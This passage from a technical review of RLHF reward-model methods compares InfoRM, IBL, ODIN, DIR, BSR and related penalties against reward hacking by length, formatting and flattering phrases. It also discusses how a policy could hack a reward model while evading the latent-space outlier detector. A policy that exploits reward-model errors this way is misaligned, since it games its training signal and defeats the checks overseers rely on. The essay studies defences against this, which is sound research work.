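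The extra freedom could let a policy collapse into giving nearly the same answer to every prompt, which a KL penalty discourages. IBL penalizes each response separately, although Miao and colleagues describe it as a constraint on the distribution of responses. A policy that collapsed this way would therefore incur no greater penalty than a varied one if the repeated answer's latent vector were close to μ.

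### Results against a KL penalty

The table compares policies trained with InfoRM and IBL to policies trained with InfoRM alone or with InfoRM and a KL penalty. Each figure is the IBL policy's win rate minus its loss rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

| Base model | InfoRM alone, Anthropic-Helpful | InfoRM alone, Anthropic-Harmless | InfoRM with KL, Anthropic-Helpful | InfoRM with KL, Anthropic-Harmless |
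|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +4.0 | +22.9 | +44.0 | +5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.0 | +25.7 | +45.6 | +6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +12.1 | +21.7 | +34.8 | +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +3.4 | +15.2 | +34.2 | +4.1 |

Adding IBL to InfoRM helped most on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking. With Llama 3, InfoRM alone trailed the KL-penalized standard model by 2.2 points on Anthropic-Harmless, while InfoRM with IBL led it by 23.3. With the 2024 mix of prompts, which carries a lower risk of hacking, the lead of InfoRM with IBL over InfoRM alone shrank to 2.3 points on Anthropic-Helpful and 8.7 on Anthropic-Harmless. A smaller lead is expected if IBL works mainly by preventing hacking.

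The leads of 34 to 46 points over the KL penalty on helpfulness are harder to interpret because the penalty may have been too strong for those prompts. The team chose the penalty's strength from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, but the comparisons show only one setting for each model. Early stopping also beat the KL penalty on these prompts, although the two had about the same effect in Gao and colleagues' runs.

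IBL led the KL penalty by only 4 to 6 points on harmlessness, where the KL penalty worked well. The better argument for IBL is that one setting improved results on both kinds of prompt with every base model, while the KL penalty seems to have helped one at the expense of the other. Plotting both test scores across a range of strengths for each penalty would show whether any KL setting could match IBL.

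### Is the penalty a form of pessimism?

Miao and colleagues also claim that IBL is theoretically equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which trains the policy on the lowest reward plausible given the data.

Suppose the latent vector has one entry, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the original responses, and the reward is a weight times that entry. The best estimate of the weight from the preference data is 1, but any weight from 0.5 to 1.5 is compatible with the data. A response whose entry is 1 has an estimated reward of 1 and a worst-case reward of 0.5, and a response whose entry is 4 has an estimated reward of 4 and a worst-case reward of 2. The worst-case reward is always the estimated reward minus half the entry's distance from 0, which is the IBL objective with γ = 0.5.

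With more entries, the derivation takes all weight vectors θ within a certain range of the estimate θ̂ and finds that the lowest reward among them is

θ̂ᵀs − √B × √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s),

where B sets the width of the range. Replacing s with s − μ in the second term gives IBL.

The argument requires several assumptions that InfoRM doesn't satisfy exactly. The reward must be linear in the latent vector and the encoder must be fixed, but InfoRM computes the score with a multilayer network and trains the encoder together with it. The preference data must also consist of independent draws from the original policy, but the team trained InfoRM on Anthropic's preference data, whose responses came from different models.

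IBL is also more cautious than the pessimistic objective it is derived from, so the two are not strictly "equivalent". The pessimistic objective would use the single weight vector that gives the lowest average reward over all of a policy's responses. The derivation instead picks the worst weights separately for each response, which gives an equal or lower value. In the one-entry example, suppose a policy writes responses at +4 and −4 equally often. Its average reward is zero whatever the weight, so the pessimistic objective subtracts nothing, but picking the weight separately for each response subtracts 2 from each.

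Even if every assumption holds, the range of plausible weights covers only errors due to limited data. If annotators consistently favor longer answers, more data will narrow the range around a wrong weight. Pessimism of this kind still penalizes extreme latent vectors, which limits how far a policy can exploit length, but it doesn't correct the preference for length.

### An outlier could be a good answer

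Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the policy's responses, so some distance from the original ones may reflect improvement. The 2024 paper observes that most hacked responses are outliers and infers that outliers are generally hacked. But that also depends on how many good responses are outliers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are hacked, and that 45 of those and 100 of the other 950 are outliers. Flagging outliers would then catch 90% of the hacked responses, but only 31% of the flagged responses would be hacked.

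The published plots suggest that false alarms were much rarer than this. In the 2025 results, the responses GPT-4 considered normal stayed close to the original ones, while the flagged responses formed a separate group at larger distances. This is good evidence that most outliers in these runs were responses with the listed faults, but Miao and colleagues don't report false-alarm or detection rates.

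The test was also favorable to IBL, because these fairly small models had short training runs and little opportunity to develop good answers unlike anything they had written before. A policy that learned to check its arithmetic or admit uncertainty might well produce unfamiliar latent vectors, which IBL would penalize.

GPT-4's labels also limit what the results can show. The prompt lists only repetition, excessive caution and deviation from the topic, so GPT-4 would usually label a fluent but confidently false answer as normal. The pattern held on TruthfulQA, among other datasets, but with these labels that shows only that InfoRM separates the listed faults on TruthfulQA's questions, not that false answers are outliers.

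Hacked responses also seem to be unusual by a measure that doesn't rely on InfoRM's latent space. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* found that "energy loss", a quantity computed in the policy's final layers, rose more in hacked responses than in normal ones with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. But this work comes from the same group, and the 2025 InfoRM paper uses the same GPT-4 labelling procedure, so the energy loss result isn't an independent check of the labels.

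People could provide that check by rating a random mix of outliers and ordinary responses without being told which were outliers. Their ratings would give both error rates. A cheaper check is possible in the 2024 simulations because they have a gold model. Comparing each response's latent distance with its gold score would show whether outliers are worse, without using GPT-4. Neither InfoRM paper reports this comparison.

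Miao and colleagues argue that the outlier pattern is unique to InfoRM, because outliers among a standard reward model's hidden states didn't reliably mark hacked responses. They base this claim on t-SNE plots, not on Mahalanobis distances. A fair comparison would require reducing the standard model's hidden state to 128 entries, since estimating a usable covariance matrix for 4,096 entries takes more than 4,096 responses. If the reduced hidden states separated hacked responses from others as well as InfoRM's latent space does, the benefit would come from having fewer dimensions rather than from the bottleneck.

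### Few outliers could mean hidden errors

Policies trained against InfoRM had the fewest outliers, which could mean that they hack less or that their errors don't show up in InfoRM's latent space. The same latent vector determines both the score and the distance used to identify outliers. If two responses differ only in something the encoder discards, such as whether a date is correct, they get the same score and the same distance.

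To earn more reward than the original policy ever did, a policy has to produce latent vectors unlike the original policy's, and their distance from those vectors may reveal the change. But it can also raise its average reward by always producing latent vectors like those of the original policy's best responses. This is what training should achieve if the new responses are as good as those, but if only the latent vectors are similar, the policy is hacking the reward model with few or no outliers.

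InfoRM's accuracy on TruthfulQA suggests that such cases are plausible. With Llama 2 as the base model, it picked the true answer to fewer than half of the questions. Many false answers must therefore have latent vectors that score at least as high as those of true ones.

Several results still favor the simpler explanation that InfoRM's policies hack less. GPT-4 flagged fewer of their responses as hacking, without using the latent space. Their win rates fell late in training only on harmlessness prompts, where a few outliers remained, and their gold scores kept rising. None of these measures comes from InfoRM, but all show the same broad pattern as its latent space.

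The evidence on hacking is weaker for ensembles and WARM, which the team judged only by outliers in InfoRM's latent space. This test favors InfoRM, because its policy was trained to score well in that space. For policies trained with IBL, a low outlier count is even weaker evidence, because the training objective penalized outliers directly. Only the GPT-4 comparisons show that those policies' responses improved.

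A second InfoRM, trained on different preference data and never used as a reward, would be a better detector. Responses that exploit errors specific to the first model's encoder might appear as outliers in the second model's latent space. The second model would still miss errors that both models learned from the same kind of biased labels, so a developer would also need people to read some of the responses with ordinary latent vectors.

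## Is it better to constrain a named cue or the size of the hidden state?

When developers can name a cue they are worried about, penalizing it has so far worked better than a general bottleneck. But the penalty covers only the cues they name, and it can also remove real quality that correlates with them. Limiting the size of the hidden state requires no list of cues and can also weaken the influence of length, though it is less clear why this works.

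### ODIN gives length its own reward head

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, attach two linear heads to the same hidden state, one for quality and one for length. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the sum of their outputs, r_Q + r_L. An extra loss then assigns length to one head:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation across a training batch, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L rises exactly in step with length and r_Q is uncorrelated with it. Another term penalizes any overlap between the two heads' weight vectors. After training, developers discard the length head and use r_Q alone as the reward.

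The team trained ODIN from Vicuna-7B on about 22,000 human-labelled pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for a standard model. Kendall's τ between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. (This is the share of response pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.)

ODIN still favored longer answers. It gave the longer response the higher score in about 73% of test pairs, although the longer response was the chosen one in only 66%. The standard model did so in 78%. The figure for ODIN is calculated from its accuracy, which was 82.4% when the chosen response was longer and 45.4% when it was shorter (0.66 × 0.824 + 0.34 × 0.546).

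Both results can hold because the correlation pools responses to different prompts, while a preference compares two responses to the same prompt. Suppose typical lengths range evenly from 50 to 1,000 tokens across prompts, and the two responses to each prompt differ in length by 10%. A reward model that gives the longer response 1 and the shorter one 0 ranks purely by length, but its scores have a correlation with length of only about 0.1. Penalizing the correlation between score differences and length differences within pairs would address this.

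The evidence from policy training is stronger. Chen and colleagues trained many policies with PPO and a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm, then compared GPT-4's ratings at equal response lengths. At every length above about 210 tokens, the best ODIN policies beat the best policies trained with the standard reward model, even though the standard model's runs had a larger search budget that included clipped rewards and explicit length penalties. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's policies in comparisons at three matched lengths. Comparing InfoRM's policies at equal lengths would show whether they are better or just shorter.

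### Penalizing information about a chosen attribute

Pearson correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalize mutual information instead, which is zero only if two variables are fully independent. Their method, DIR, aims to maximize

I(preference; responses) − λ I(preference; b),

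where b is an attribute that the developer names, such as whether the chosen response is the longer one. The first term leads to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, as it does in InfoRM. For the second, they use the fact that a score can't carry more information about b than the hidden states it comes from, so they penalize the information in the hidden states.

To estimate that information, DIR trains a small classifier, q, to predict b from the difference between the two responses' hidden states. The estimator, called CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound), is

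average log q(correct b) − average log q(b from a random pair in the batch).

Suppose half the pairs have each value of b, and the classifier is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. The first average is −0.33 and the second is −1.20, so the estimate is 0.88 nats. The true mutual information is 0.37 nats, so the bound is loose here. If the classifier can only guess, both averages are −0.69 and the estimate is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model to lower the estimate along with the Bradley-Terry loss. (The published formula has the opposite sign on the penalty, which would increase the information about b. This is presumably a misprint.)

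The estimate is a reliable upper bound only if the classifier is good. The backbone could store length in a form that a two-layer classifier can't detect, which would lower the penalty without removing the information. Training a new, larger classifier on the trained model's hidden states would reveal this.

Reducing length to a yes-or-no attribute also loses part of the advantage over Pearson correlation. Suppose response lengths are spread evenly around 300 tokens, and a hidden feature measures only how close a response's length is to 300. Knowing which of two responses is closer doesn't tell you which is longer, so neither ODIN's correlation nor DIR's classifier would detect this dependence on length.

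With Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of 80,000 preference pairs, DIR modestly lowered the correlation between score and response length on RM-Bench, from 0.53 to 0.47. The chosen responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707), so a standard model's scores can rise with length even when the labels don't favor longer responses overall.

Formatting gave a clearer result. The team added training pairs in which the preferred response differed from the other only by bold text (0.7% of all pairs) or list formatting (1.4%). A standard model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, while DIR preferred them 51.2% and 52.0% of the time. DIR was more accurate than the standard model on three parts of RewardBench and less accurate on one, where it scored 93.0% against 98.3%.

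### Teaching a model which changes shouldn't matter

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for counterfactual invariance, which means that a response's score would stay the same if only its length changed. Checking this directly would require cutting a 100-token response to 50 tokens without changing anything else, which is rarely possible. The method therefore only requires the reward to be statistically independent of the spurious factor, a weaker condition that does not guarantee the reward is unaffected by that factor.

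According to Li and colleagues, its penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two groups of values u and v, it is

MMD² = average k(u, u′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 × average k(u, v),

where k is a similarity function. The penalty is zero when the two groups have the same distribution and grows as they separate.

If the true reward doesn't depend on length, invariance implies independence, but independence doesn't imply invariance. A reward model that adds a point for longer essays and subtracts one for longer factual answers could be independent of length over a balanced dataset, yet its score for almost any response would change with length. Li and colleagues also warn that matching distributions too strictly could erase real differences between good and bad responses.

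Other methods use edited examples to specify which differences should not affect the reward. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to identify the attributes that determine quality and to write improved and degraded versions of responses. It also adds pairs that differ only in spurious ways and labels them as ties. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a tie means each response has a 0.5 probability of being preferred, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Every variant trained with these neutral pairs was more robust than the one trained on the quality edits alone. The edits are imperfect because changing a response's quality often changes its style, and changing its style can affect its quality.

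*reWordBench* (2025) adds a penalty that keeps a response's score close to its paraphrase's score. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy under rewording on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category. Policies that used the regularized model won up to 59% of comparisons with those that used a standard one. The penalty also helped against changes quite unlike paraphrasing, so the training examples don't need to cover every possible change. It didn't help on safety prompts, which the training data didn't explicitly include.

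CausalRM, by a different Yang and colleagues, also doesn't constrain a named cue. Its adversarial loss penalizes preference information in the vector that the reward head doesn't use, so it would tend to push a spurious cue into the vector that the head uses.

### InfoRM against a named-cue penalty

Li and colleagues object that InfoRM can't guarantee that it will remove a given cue, because its loss doesn't specify one. They compared the two methods by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some training responses. In the hardest setting, 80% of pairs contained the phrase, and it appeared in the chosen response 70% of the time. For the test, they added the phrase to rejected responses.

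| Reward model | Accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with the phrase on rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4 | 79.7 |
| InfoRM | 86.4 | 84.0 |
| DIR | 87.2 | 86.2 |

InfoRM did much better than the standard model, even though its training didn't specify which phrase to ignore. This fits the earlier calculations. If the phrase appears in only one response of each affected pair, it carries about 0.095 bits about the label, but recording where it appears takes 1.5 bits, so at β = 0.1 the penalty for recording it exactly is larger than the benefit. DIR was still slightly better in this setting, but InfoRM was ahead by 1.5 points on the same test when only 20% of the pairs contained the phrase.

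DIR's advantage was larger in policy training, with length as the named cue. PPO with DIR raised a Llama 3.1 policy's average score on nine capability benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2%, while PPO with InfoRM left it at 62.8%. However, 2.8 points of that 3.4-point gap came from one trivia benchmark, where the policy scored 55.9% with DIR and 30.6% with InfoRM. With a second policy, DIR led by 3.9 points on average and scored higher on eight of the nine benchmarks.

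On a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for response length, a Llama 3.1 policy trained with DIR won 19.7% of comparisons against a GPT-4 model. A policy trained with a public standard reward model won 13.2%, and one trained with InfoRM won 11.0%. In its own team's tests, InfoRM had beaten standard reward models. Its latent size and β may need retuning for new data, and a team testing its own method against InfoRM has less reason to search for the best settings. Still, few other groups have tested InfoRM, and this result suggests that the original gains may not transfer easily.

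### How hidden-state size affects the score

For a linear head with weight vector w and no bias, the score is

r = w · h = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos θ,

where h is the hidden state, ‖·‖ is a vector's length (its norm), and θ is the angle between the two vectors. A response can therefore score higher because its hidden state points in a better direction or because it is larger.

Once a pair is ranked correctly, enlarging its hidden states lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. If the scores differ by 0.8 points, doubling both hidden states raises the difference to 1.6 and cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.18, with no change in the ranking. Training can keep lowering the loss this way, and it may enlarge some hidden states more than others. Suppose ‖w‖ = 1 and two responses both have cos θ = 0.1, but their hidden states have norms of 20 and 60. Their scores are 2 and 6, so the second has a 98% predicted chance of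 being preferred, even though both hidden states are equally aligned with the "good" direction.

Hong, Lee and colleagues argue in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that this uneven growth is the main source of overoptimization, which they define as accuracy rising on familiar data while falling on unfamiliar data. To reduce it, they propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), which adds a penalty with weight λ to keep each batch's rewards centered on zero.

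The printed formula penalizes only the average reward in the batch, which wouldn't limit extremes, since rewards of +50 and −50 average zero. But the paper's gradient matches a penalty on each reward separately. If that penalty is λr² with λ = 0.01, moving a pair's scores from ±2 to ±3 lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by only 0.016 but raises the penalty by 0.10. Training would therefore stop pushing the scores apart well before they became extreme.

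*When Distance Distracts* (2025) describes a related problem with the distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient for a linear head is proportional to h_chosen − h_rejected. If two pairs have the same score difference but one pair's hidden states are ten times farther apart, that pair changes the head ten times as much. Subtle differences in quality may therefore have little influence on training. The proposed method, NormBT, normalizes the updates to counter this.

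### What the size experiments found

Hong and colleagues labelled preferences with a gold reward model and tested reward models on seen and unseen prompts, with responses from seen and unseen language models. Responses from unseen models hurt performance more than unseen prompts did. For one standard reward model on unseen prompts, Kendall's τ with the gold ranking fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses also came from unseen models.

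BSR agreed best with the gold model in all four combinations, and its advantage grew with model size. Another baseline, which removed the norm from the score altogether, did worse than the standard model everywhere. The norm must carry some useful information, so the problem can't simply be that scores depend on it.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. In the second half of training, the gold score stagnated with the standard reward model but kept rising with BSR.

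In a test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, answers from the BSR policy averaged 1,337 on AlpacaEval's length measure, compared with 2,180 for the standard reward model's policy and 2,247 before reinforcement learning. The length-adjusted win rate was 9.0% with BSR and 8.4% with the standard model. The 7% increase reported in the abstract is relative, and the absolute gain of 0.6 points is too small to distinguish from chance on about 800 prompts. The shorter answers are the clearer result, and BSR achieved them without a length penalty.

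### More accuracy, or less weight on style?

BSR and DIR used the same preference collection and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbones, which allows a rough comparison on RM-Bench. The Normal score covers pairs whose responses have the same style, so style can't help or hurt. The standard model is a public model trained on the same collection.

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
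| Standard | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| BSR, λ = 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| BSR, λ = 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |
| DIR for length, λ = 1 | 47.9 | 73.6 | 88.9 | 69.4 |
| DIR for length, λ = 10 | 64.4 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 70.2 |

The strongest versions of both methods gain about as much accuracy on Hard pairs as they lose on Easy ones, and they are slightly less accurate on pairs with equal style. They seem to reduce the weight on style without getting better at finding errors. This can still help, because a policy exploits whatever style the reward model overvalues. Hong and colleagues cite evidence from RM-Bench's creators that Hard accuracy correlates best with the quality of the resulting policy, while Easy accuracy hardly correlates with it.

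DIR shows no gain on Hard pairs at λ = 1, the setting Li and colleagues chose for their main experiments because λ = 10 lowered accuracy on RewardBench. The reported Hard score may even be too high, since the overall score implies about 45.5. A large change in how the reward model weighs style is therefore unlikely to explain their better policies at λ = 1.

### Could size explain the gains from InfoRM and GRM?

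InfoRM already penalizes the size of its latent vectors, because its KL term includes half the squared norm of the latent mean. A mean vector of norm 10 adds 50 nats to that term, or 5 to the loss at β = 0.1. Some of the effect that Miao and colleagues attribute to removing irrelevant information could therefore come from keeping the latent vectors small.

The match isn't exact, because InfoRM's decoder is a multilayer network that can turn small latent differences into large score differences. Training the same reward head with a plain squared-norm penalty and no noise would distinguish between the explanations. If this version performed as well as InfoRM, the noise and the information-theoretic account would add little.

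GRM's text loss may also limit the size of the hidden state. The language-model head computes its raw outputs from the hidden state, so doubling the hidden state doubles the gap between two tokens' outputs. A gap of 2 gives odds of 7.4 to 1, and a gap of 4 gives 55 to 1. The text loss would penalize overconfident predictions unless the head's weights shrank to compensate. Yang and colleagues found that generic text works nearly as well as preferred responses. A limit on size could explain this, but so could their own explanation that the loss preserves pretrained features.

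Hong and colleagues measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions they spread across, and the results are compatible with both accounts. The effective rank was 23 on training data and 34 on RM-Bench for the standard model, and about 33.5 on both for BSR. Standard training had apparently compressed the hidden states for familiar text, and BSR prevented that. The same measurement on GRM would show whether its text loss has a similar effect.

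Even the evidence from BSR doesn't establish that the hidden state's size is the main cause of poor generalization, because BSR penalizes rewards and affects norms only indirectly. Uneven norms could result from extreme scores rather than cause poor generalization. The experiments compare BSR with other changes to the Bradley-Terry loss, not with InfoRM or GRM. A useful test would measure norms in all three on the same unfamiliar responses, then check whether adding BSR to InfoRM or GRM improves either method further.

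### What each method needs to know in advance

ODIN and DIR need a cue that someone has already noticed and can measure. Length is easy to count, but a confident tone or a shallow show of expertise would need its own detector. Adding more cues can weaken the protection. When Li and colleagues penalized only the flattering phrase, accuracy on the altered responses was 88.6% in one setting, compared with 82.6% for a standard model. When they penalized length as well, accuracy fell to 84.4%.

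Penalizing a named cue can also remove information about quality. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the better response is longer 90% of the time, and the label picks the better response 75% of the time. Even a perfect measure of quality carries about 0.29 nats of information about whether the chosen response is longer. Storing that measure lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by only 0.13, so at λ = 1 an exact version of DIR's penalty would push the model to blur the quality signal. Collecting more pairs in which the shorter response is better can reduce this damage, because such pairs weaken the link between length and quality.

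Invariance training needs examples of changes that shouldn't affect the score. Paraphrases are easy to generate, but someone has to decide that wording doesn't matter, which would be wrong for a poem or a legal clause.

BSR, InfoRM and GRM require none of this knowledge. The developer sets only a penalty strength and, for InfoRM, a latent size. But the training losses don't identify what the penalty removed. If a BSR policy gives shorter answers, the developer can't tell from the loss whether padding or useful detail disappeared. To find out, they need controlled edits that change one feature at a time, and those tests require the same list of suspected cues as a penalty on named cues.
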